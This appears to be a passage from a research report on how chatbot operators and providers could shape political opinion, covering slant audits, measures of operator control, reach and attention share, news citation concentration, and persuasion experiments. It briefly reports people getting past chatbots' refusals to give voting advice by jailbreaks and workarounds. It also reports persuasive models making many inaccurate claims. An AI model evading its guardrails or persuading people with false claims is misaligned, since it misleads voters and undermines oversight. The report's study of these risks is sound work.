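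Researchers have paid less attention to how often readers notice a change. A fair test would show people single answers, some from the altered setting and some from the default, and subtract the share of default answers they wrongly flag as altered from the share of altered answers they correctly flag. Showing two answers side by side would make the difference easier to see than in ordinary use. In the Princeton audit, the slant seemed to come from what answers emphasised, while their tone and the lean of their cited sources stayed the same. One outward sign was that memory cut the share of answers listing the Republican first from 56% to 48% for Democratic users, a change few people would spot in their own chats.

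### Bits per answer

Information theory offers a way to put the operator's control into a single number. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later senses. Channel capacity is the most information that one end of a noisy line can reliably pass to the other. To apply it to an operator, let S be the setting and Y what an observer sees in the answer. Then

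C = max I(S; Y), with I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y|S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the setting. The maximum is over how often the operator uses each setting.

Take an operator with two settings, one favouring each side in a referendum. If readers can always tell which setting produced an answer, H(Y) is 1 and H(Y|S) is 0, so the capacity is 1 bit per answer. If readers mistake each setting for the other 10% of the time, it falls to

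C = 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

A 10% error rate removes almost half the capacity, and at 50% nothing is left. Four settings that readers never confuse carry 2 bits.

The measure captures how much an operator could change the answers, whether or not they do so. The researcher has to change the settings directly, because in normal use something else might have caused both the change of setting and the change in answers. A per-answer figure applies only if the operator can choose a new setting for each answer. An operator who picks one of two settings for the whole country and keeps it for a year passes on at most 1 bit in total, however many people read the answers.

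Capacity in bits also doesn't measure consequences. A switch between British and American spelling carries 1 bit, the same as a switch between endorsing one candidate and endorsing the other. The result also depends on where the researcher measures. If readers cannot detect a slant at all, the capacity from the operator's choice to the reader's guess of that choice is zero, even though the text differs and may still change minds.

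Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a sharper version. They study how much power an AI assistant leaves its user, but the mathematics also applies to an operator. If someone swaps two settings, so that the one for "yes" produces answers for "no" and vice versa, an observer who knows about the swap can still identify the setting from the answers as well as before, so the information is unchanged. But an operator who doesn't know about the swap gets the wrong result every time.

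They compare this with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that counts outcomes attained. If C(g) is the probability that an operator gets outcome g when trying for it,

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. With ζ = 2 and two outcomes that each succeed 90% of the time, power is log₂(0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.70. Swap the wires and each succeeds 10% of the time, so power drops to about −5.6 while the channel still carries 0.53 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that reliable attainment guarantees a minimum of information, while plenty of information guarantees no attainment.

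The attainment measure is better for an operator with known aims. However, someone still has to list the outcomes, and the formula gives a change of spelling the same weight as a change of endorsement. Weighting them differently requires evidence on how answers affect readers.

### Where the answers stand by default

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had ordinary Americans judge the slant of the anonymised answers in head-to-head comparisons. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four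 times that of Google's. In a later run, in late summer 2025, Grok came out furthest left, according to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*.

The study also included a small test of steerability. A simple instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, and people rated the resulting answers as better. So any deployer could remove at least part of the slant this way. Testing an instruction to be partisan would have shown more about how far an operator can move the outputs.

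Perceived slant depends on the readers as well as the model. When OpenAI defended its approach, the researchers replied that they were assessing how users perceive the default, regardless of what the companies intended (Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). Hall concedes that users may see an accurate answer as slanted.

The Washington Post reused these questions in June 2026 but had a reporter mark by hand whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). To check consistency, the newspaper asked each question five times and had a small AI model sort the replies. The model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots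 still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab markets as conservative, did so in half of its answers. Grok leaned left overall but took a purely right-leaning position on transgender rights that matches Musk's. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, but a result on one topic is not enough to establish that.

The Post's system prompt told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level. That leaves little room for a second side, so the instruction probably made the answers more one-sided. Anthropic complained that the test did not reflect how people use Claude, and Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Some of the questions are also odd tests of political leaning. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and plenty of conservatives would answer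 no. The 80% figure therefore applies to GPT-5.5 under that prompt and is a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users see.

Providers have also run their own tests. Anthropic's, from late 2025, uses AI models to grade even-handedness, meaning whether a model treats political requests from both sides alike. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers, the highest figure of any model tested. Hall calls such studies serious but objects to companies grading themselves, partly because AI graders often disagree with the public about what is slanted.

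| Company | Americans' ratings, early 2025 | Anthropic's even-handedness score, late 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments, Washington Post, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Furthest left | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| xAI | Second furthest left | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Google | Close to neutral | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral | – | 70% (V4 Pro) |

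The audits agree about Google and OpenAI but disagree about the other two. New model versions may explain some of the disagreement, but the choice of test also matters. Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models leaned centre-left on abstract questionnaires but were centrist on real Swiss referendums, with a preference for the status quo. Language alone could change the result. A Mistral model approved 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh.

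Combined scores are even harder to interpret. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources (Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026)). Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Because the 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, the answers could have had a large slant or hardly any.

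### The developer interface and the consumer app

In October 2026 Convovo, a studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, using the prompt "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. They chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. The local electorate made only some difference. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that GPT still picked the Democrat 57 times in 67 safely Republican districts.

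Parikh had used the API, which developers use to connect a model to their own products. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. OpenAI replied that demanding a recommendation from a developer tool "doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". Parikh later used simple workarounds to get the apps to recommend candidates, and their choices largely matched those from the API. He expects the same leanings to appear in vaguer conversations, such as one about which issues matter most.

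Parikh also repeated 30 races with web search switched off, at the request of the news site TechCrunch. GPT picked the Democrat in 24, picked the Republican in one, and declined the other five. Grok declined 27 times and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is in its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. Thirty races is a small sample, but the test is a good example of what changing one setting can reveal. The result may also help explain why Grok looked left-leaning in June and Republican in October, although those two tests used different versions and questions.

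OpenAI's objection is fair when applied to ChatGPT's users. Wang and colleagues compared APIs with consumer apps for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The APIs were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate and 2.1 points more consistent. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts, or changing other settings, did not reliably close the gap. The tests covered knowledge, social bias and flattery, so they don't show which way a political result would shift. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that unannounced updates add to the problem.

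But the API result matters for a different group, the people who use products built on GPT-6.1 Sol. The deployer's prompt and OpenAI's training together shape the outputs they see, without ChatGPT's own safeguards. An audit should test the model through the same route as the people whose exposure it is meant to measure.

### What refusals take away from deployers

Refusals can limit how far a deployer can steer a model's outputs. Suppose a deployer has two settings, one for each candidate, and the model refuses a share r of requests under either setting. The capacity is then 1 − r bits per answer, so a model that refuses 90% of the time leaves the deployer 0.1 bits. If the model instead refuses every request to favour candidate A and none to favour B, readers see either a refusal or praise for B, and the capacity is 1 bit, although the deployer can push readers only in the direction the provider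 chose.

Models have become less consistent about refusing. *What AI models really think about politics*, from October 2024, describes chatbots so reluctant to give voting advice that the writer used a jailbreak. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude told a voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to choose Karen Bass over Nithya Raman. ChatGPT almost never named a candidate in the Princeton audit before the midterms, yet the OpenAI model that Parikh tested through the API named one almost every time. That suggests much of ChatGPT's restraint comes from the product around the model, which doesn't constrain other deployers. The think tank Brookings tested seven chatbots and found the guardrails against political answers easy to get around, except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

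Providers also limit deployers by contract. In 2024, the terms of service of both OpenAI and Anthropic banned the use of their models for political campaigning. A deployer who breaks such a rule can lose access, but the rule doesn't affect the model's answers until the provider notices the violation.

Neither kind of limit binds the provider, which chooses which requests the model refuses and can train a refusal away or exempt a customer from the terms. The provider can also add text that deployers never see. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that each of Parikh's requests to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that he had not written and could not read or remove. He thinks they may be hidden instructions, but they could also be routine text, such as a description of the search tool.

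To measure how much the rules limit a deployer's influence, a researcher would run the same experiment twice, once with every setting open to a deployer and once with every setting open to the provider, and compare the results. Outsiders can run only the deployer version on a closed model, so their result is a lower bound on what the provider could do. For example, a model that refused every political instruction from deployers would score close to zero in that version, but its provider could still shift its answers in the next round of post-training.

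## How many people the outputs reach, and what else they read

The next link after control is reach, the share of a population that receives a model's outputs in a given period. Providers' announced user numbers are a rough starting point for estimating it. OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists earlier announcements, from 100 million in November 2023 to over 900 million in February 2026.

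| Service | Latest count | Period | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion users | Week | December 2026 |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion users | Month | October 2026 |
| Google's AI Mode (a chatbot inside search) | Over 1 billion users | Month | May 2026 |
| Google's AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Over 2.5 billion users | Month | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | About 40 million customers | Not stated | November 2026 |

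The Gemini count comes from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The two search counts come from PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, and Anthropic's count comes from Mediasat.

These counts are hard to compare. Someone who opens an app once in thirty days counts as a monthly user, but not as a weekly user in most weeks. OpenAI reported a billion monthly users in June 2026 and did not pass a billion weekly users until August. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Gemini's billion users without a time period, so a reader could easily compare that figure with ChatGPT's weekly one. Anthropic did not separate consumers from businesses, so a firm with a thousand employees might count once or a thousand times.

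Even a perfect count of the people reached would overstate influence, because people ask chatbots about many things and read much else. An operator who slants answers about immigration, for example, gains little influence over a user who only wants help with a cover letter. When ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, OpenAI and a Harvard economist studied how people used it. Their paper, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, reports that 28.1% of conversations were about writing, 28.3% sought guidance and 21.3% sought information.

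### Reach, market share and attention share

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February, 49% said they use a chatbot. About 34% use one at least several times a week and 24% at least daily. The shares who use each individual chatbot add up to 116%, so the average chatbot user uses about 2.4 of them.

| Chatbot | US adults who ever use it | Share of all mentions |
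|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 38% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 15% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 12% |
| Grok | 8% | 7% |
| Claude | 6% | 5% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 3% |

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over.

The last column of the table is a crude market share, meaning a service's portion of all use. Economists summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). If sⱼ is the market share of service j in percent,

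HHI = Σ sⱼ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) runs from near 0, when many small services split the market, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized services that would produce the same score. Pew's figures give an HHI of about 2,300, equivalent to a little over four equal-sized chatbots. But this calculation counts someone who tries Gemini twice a year the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day, so it probably understates ChatGPT's lead.

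Counting questions would be a better way to measure reach if companies counted them the same way. An OpenAI manager said in autumn 2026 that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five Google handles. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI didn't give its source for Google's total, the time period or the countries covered. An outside estimate from mid-2025 was about 12%.

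Neither reach nor market share takes account of what else each person reads. Attention share does. Give every person one unit of attention, divide it equally among the sources that person uses, and average each source's portion over the whole population. If person i uses nᵢ sources and there are N people, the attention share of source j is

aⱼ = (1/N) × Σ 1/nᵢ

where the sum runs over the people who use j.

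In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 40 get all their news from chatbot A. Another 40 divide their attention equally among chatbot B, the newspaper, television and radio. The remaining 20 use only the newspaper, television and radio. Each chatbot reaches 40 people, but A gets all of its users' attention to news, while B gets a quarter.

| Source | Reach | Market share | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
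| Chatbot A | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| Chatbot B | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| Newspaper, television, radio (each) | 60% | 23% | 17% |

Chatbot A has less reach than the newspaper but more than twice its attention share. The HHI is about 2,070 when calculated from market shares and 2,530 when calculated from attention shares. The first figure is lower because market shares don't reflect that 40 people depend on one source. Economists also use attention shares to calculate the media power index, which estimates how large a vote gap a news owner could close.

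Dividing attention equally among sources is an assumption, and a researcher who knew how long people spent with each source could weight them by time instead. Attention shares can also differ from race to race, so a single share for "politics" would be too coarse. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters said they rely on chatbots for races low on the ballot, where news coverage is thinner. A voter who has four sources on the Senate race, including a chatbot, may have only the chatbot for the county assessor. The chatbot's share of attention would then be 25% for the Senate race and 100% for the assessor's.

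### News and elections

Few people rely on chatbots for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports weekly use of 10% across its international survey, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% of respondents call AI their main news source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through platforms.

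Those figures allow a rough guess at attention share. If the 1% used nothing else and the other 9% each had three more sources, all chatbots together would have an attention share of 1 + 9/4, or about 3%. The true figure could be lower, because chatbot users tend to read a lot of news. Of the heaviest news consumers, 18% get news from chatbots, compared with 7% of people who check the news once a day.

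Social media is a much larger source of news. Reuters Institute (2026) found that, across 48 markets, social media and video networks have overtaken television and news organisations' own sites as the most widely used way to get news. Some 58% of US adults call social media an important way to keep up with news and 13% call it the most important, according to Pew Research Center's *What is your civic personality?*.

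Elections show a similar gap between general and political use. In mid-October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms (11% of those under 50 and 4% of those 50 and over), according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of that 8%, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote. About 3% of adults therefore asked a chatbot for voting suggestions. That is several million people, enough to matter in a close race if the answers swayed many of them.

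*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters on which sources they expected to use to learn about candidates. 15% were likely to use a chatbot, while 68% named news articles, 62% Google Search, 62% friends, family or colleagues, 57% candidates' websites and 53% social media. Chatbots therefore made up about 5% of all the mentions. Calculating their exact attention share would require each respondent's full list of sources, which the published totals don't give. Among voters who were undecided about Congress, 9% expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans, so an operator hoping to sway undecided voters would have reached a smaller share of them than of decided voters.

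Still, attention share measures each source separately, so it may understate the influence of a chatbot that people use to judge their other sources. If someone spends equal time on four newspapers and ChatGPT, and asks ChatGPT which newspaper to believe, ChatGPT has more than a fifth of the influence on what they believe. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, according to the Reuters Institute. Among Americans who used chatbots for election information, 71% were checking things they had read or heard elsewhere.

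### Use that people don't report

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) found that in August 2025, 9% of American adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% said rarely, for a total of 25%. Six months later only 13% said they use chatbots to get news, although overall use of chatbots had been growing. The later survey asked a yes-or-no question of people who had already said they use chatbots, and many occasional users probably answered no. Comparing the two surveys could therefore suggest either growth from 9% to 13% or a sharp fall from 25% to 13%.

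Counting only chatbot users leaves out people who read AI summaries in search, which is a bigger gap. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries, 30% said they didn't and 10% were not sure. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot. The unsure respondents are a problem for any survey, because people can't report reading AI summaries they didn't recognise.

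It is also unclear how often these summaries deal with politics. Google switches AI Overviews off for some news searches, especially those about breaking stories, but shows them for background questions related to the news. The May poll found that four times as many voters planned to use Google Search as planned to use a chatbot, but only Google has the records that would show how many of their searches about candidates would produce a summary.

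The distinction between searching and using AI is also disappearing. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described "one seamless search experience" across AI Overviews and AI Mode, and by October Google was merging both with traditional search, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Once they are merged, asking people whether they use AI in search will be of little use, because anyone who searches with Google will be using it.

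### Readers who never open the chatbot

A model also reaches people through deployers' products. If Grok Bot runs on Claude, as Musk has announced, its users will read Claude's outputs but may truthfully tell Pew that they don't use Claude. The same applies to people who use an airline's automated help desk, if it runs on Claude.

Providers publish figures for this traffic in tokens, which are units of text. Rijo reports that Google's API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, 40% more than three months before. That comes to about 46 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's API handled over 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, when 4 million developers had built something with its models, according to WERSM's *chatgpt hits 800 million weekly active users*. Much of the traffic could be computer code or text that one program sends to another, and token counts can't be converted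 into a number of readers.

To measure a model's reach through other products, a researcher would need a list of the products, the number of people using each one, and the overlap between them. The overlap matters a great deal. If product k reaches a share rₖ of the population, the model's combined reach R satisfies

largest rₖ ≤ R ≤ Σ rₖ (and never more than 100%)

Five products that each reach 10% of adults could together reach anywhere from 10%, if they all have the same users, to 50%, if they share none. If use of each product were independent of the others, they would together reach 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Token counts don't measure this overlap. Providers know which deployers they bill and deployers know their own users, so estimating total reach would require both to share records.

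People also read text that a model helped someone else write. In Pew's February survey, 38% of employed adults said they use chatbots for tasks at work. If a charity worker asks ChatGPT to draft a newsletter for 2,000 supporters, OpenAI's count of users includes the worker but not the readers. Surveys of users can't measure this indirect reach, and surveys of readers would do little better because most readers don't know how a text was written.

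But the charity worker may correct the draft, so an operator has less control over these readers than over its own users. The worker is likely to remove an obvious slant but could easily miss an omission or a choice of emphasis. Comparing drafts with the versions people sent would show how much slant remains, though both are in private accounts.

### Where chatbots send attention

A chatbot that searches the web also determines which news outlets its users hear about. Many of those users read only the answer. Across 27 markets, 4% of people told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, while 9% use chatbots for news at all. The share who click through was 1% in the UK, 3% in Spain, 4% in Argentina and 8% in South Korea. The overall share was 19% for search engines and 17% for social media, mostly because many more people use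 them for news.

Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, measured whether chatbots concentrate attention on fewer outlets than people visit on their own. They first collected the owners of 9,761 news sites from Wikipedia and Wikidata, added estimates of each site's traffic, and calculated an HHI for each of 77 countries. They counted all of a country's state-controlled media as a single owner.

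Grouping sites by owner raised the HHI by a factor of 1.30 in the median country, so treating each website as separate makes a market look more diverse than it is. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median HHI was 1,715, about the same as a market with six equal owners. A market with more owners can still be more concentrated. The UK has 215 identified owners and an HHI of 1,877, while Türkiye has 26 and an HHI of 1,360. The UK's HHI is higher because of the BBC, whose 40% share of traffic contributes 1,600 points (40²).

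The ownership records seem fairly reliable. They matched an independent directory of American newspapers for 73.5% of 638 shared sites, and the matching sites had 91.9% of the traffic. Many mismatches arose because Wikipedia was slow to record a sale. Journalists in countries with higher concentration also report more pressure from owners, although the correlation is moderate (0.32).

Carragher and Carley then obtained counts of how often five AI systems cite each site. The counts came from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, and cover answers to questions that Google suggests to its users. The ratios below are medians across countries of the HHI of citations divided by the HHI of traffic. A ratio above 1 means that citations are more concentrated than traffic.

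| System | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

All five systems concentrate attention, and they do it most in countries where ownership is dispersed. They also favour similar outlets. The median correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets was 0.65, compared with the roughly 0.26 expected if the systems resembled each other only because they all follow traffic. Someone who checks ChatGPT's answer against Gemini's therefore gets a less independent second opinion than they might expect from two different brands. Checking both is still better than relying on one, since Carragher and Carley find that several systems together cite a noticeably wider range of outlets.

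One study compared two changes to the American news market. The first was Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026 for over $110 billion, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner and raised the market's estimated concentration by 9.9%. The second was hypothetical. If all the traffic that news sites get from unpaid search results passed through AI Overviews, and readers ended up at outlets in proportion to how often the summaries cited them, estimated concentration would rise by 33.3%, about 3.4 times as much. In the median country, it would rise by 26.3%.

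That comparison is between a completed merger and the most extreme version of a change still under way. It also assumes that visits follow citations, which Carragher and Carley say they cannot yet establish. They cite an estimate that users click only about one in twenty AI citations, so the more immediate effect may be that outlets lose readers altogether. Their policy point still holds. Regulators review a merger before it goes through, but Google can change which outlets its summaries cite without asking any media regulator.

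The systems showed no preference for state-controlled outlets on Ahrefs' questions, but those are mostly in English. Carragher and Carley therefore turned to Search Arena, a public collection of people's conversations with AI search tools, 40% of them in languages other than English. When people asked in their own country's language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic.

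The apparent favouritism towards state media came from low citation of large commercial outlets, which received 0.61 times the citations that their traffic predicted. State outlets received 1.01 times theirs. Russia and China supplied 1,726 of the 2,961 citations, with Chinese state media getting 1.37 times its expected share and Russian state media 0.78 times.

The effect of language is clearer. The same countries' state media received 16.7% of citations when people asked in the national language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, so an auditor who tests only in English will miss the effect.

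Several limits apply to all the citation results. Only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news sites have a known owner, and poorly documented countries may look more concentrated than they are. Ahrefs keeps its list of questions private. Each answer cites only a few sources, so some concentration is unavoidable. Carragher and Carley therefore treat these findings as hypotheses for studies that follow traffic over time. Their method also ignores the order of an answer's sources, so an outlet that supplies most of an answer counts the same as one that supplies a date.

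## How much a changed answer changes opinions and votes

A slanted answer gives the operator influence only if some of its readers think or act differently afterwards. Researchers have measured such effects since the 1920s, first for reminder cards, newspapers and doorstep campaigns, and more recently for chatbots.

### The persuasion rate

The persuasion rate is the share of people exposed to a message, and not already convinced, who change their position because of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, calculate it as

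f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

T is the group that researchers target with the message and C is the control group. In each group, y is the share of people who do what the sender wants and e is the share who receive the message. The last term, y₀, is the share who would do this without any message. Researchers who can't observe y₀ use yC instead.

In the earlier petition example, 40% of users signed and 35% would have signed anyway, leaving 65% who would not have. If everyone in the target group read the operator's version and nobody in the control group did, the persuasion rate is 5/65, or 7.7%. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, mailers raised turnout by only one percentage point, but 10% of the targeted voters received one and 80% were going to vote anyway. The persuasion rate is then 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

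| Message | What it changed | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mailed cards, New Haven, 1998 | Turnout | 1.0% |
| Doorstep canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Turnout | 15.6% |
| Personal phone calls, US, 2000 (two samples) | Turnout | 4.5% and 20.5% |
| Fox News on local cable, US, 2000 | Republican vote | 11.6% |
| Independent channel NTV, Russia, 1999 | Opposition vote | 10.2% |
| Free Washington Post subscription, Virginia, 2005 | Democratic vote | 20.0% |

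The last three rows are the closest precedents for a slanted chatbot. Their effects on vote share were 0.4 points for Fox News, 2.2 for NTV and 11.2 for the Post. These differ mostly because the outlets reached different numbers of people, and the persuasion rates are all between 10% and 20%. Slant may not explain all of the effect. In the Virginia experiment, a free subscription to the right-wing Washington Times also seemed to raise the Democratic vote, though not significantly, possibly because both papers carried news that made the Democrat look better.

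*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the formula often overstates the true persuasion rate. This can happen when the people who receive a message differ from everyone else. If only 60% of the voters who got a mailer would have voted without it, 40% were open to persuasion, and the rate falls from 50% to 25%. People who ask a chatbot about an election may also differ from other voters. The formula also subtracts anyone the message put off, so a message that wins over twelve people and repels four counts as having persuaded eight.

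Most chatbot experiments ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and report the average shift in points. A ten-point shift could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in ten went from total opposition to total support while the rest didn't move, so it doesn't necessarily mean that 10% of votes would change.

### Models that researchers told to persuade

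Hause Lin and colleagues tested open advocacy by chatbots in three national elections. In the United States, they asked 2,306 people how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of them. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them and had a larger effect on opponents. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to Science in Poland, the American effects were roughly four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Scientific American reports that many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

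The effect was nearly three times as large as the American one among more than 1,500 Canadians in the week before their April 2025 election. It fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from using facts and data. The third experiment involved more than 2,100 people in Poland. The American effect may have been smaller because most voters there already knew Trump well.

The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, but the two sides were still not equally accurate. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that such models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful, because of imbalances in the information they contain.

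*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of what makes a model persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. On average, the conditions moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The table shows how much each change to the model added to its persuasiveness.

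| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o instead of older | 3.50 |
| A program that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

The first row compares two versions of GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in August 2024 and March 2025, that are thought to be the same size. The update made the model more persuasive, though there is no sign that OpenAI intended this. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower. A provider can therefore change how persuasive its model is without intending to, and users may have no obvious way to tell.

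Any deployer can do what the third row describes by adding a line to a system prompt, and operators much smaller than the large providers can do what the second describes. When the program chose its replies, the persuasive effect of a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A large provider's advantage is therefore its existing audience of hundreds of millions of people, not its model's persuasive skill.

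Models persuaded mostly by supplying many claims that sounded checkable, and more claims tended to mean more false ones. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But the false claims themselves didn't seem to help. A large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

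*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its 6,923 participants had text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. In three of the four experiments, the conversations were about British policy. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

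| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About sixteen hours of paid preparation | 9.7 |
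| AI models | A prompt to argue with information | About 12.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and were competing for a £1,000 prize for the best performer. None of the 275 individuals tested in the first two experiments scored above the models' average. Among participants who started out opposed, 48% ended up in support after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The 48% is the closest figure these experiments give to a persuasion rate, but it doesn't exclude opponents who would have switched anyway. If 10% would have, the rate is 0.38/0.9, or about 42%. That is far above Fox News's 11.6%, but it measures what people said minutes after a conversation, not how they voted.

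The models' advantage came from speed and length. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When held to human speed and length, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. An operator could therefore favor one side of a debate without changing any argument. If a model gave short, slow answers to one campaign and long, fast ones to the other, the first campaign would lose roughly four points of persuasive effect per conversation, and its staff might assume the server was busy.

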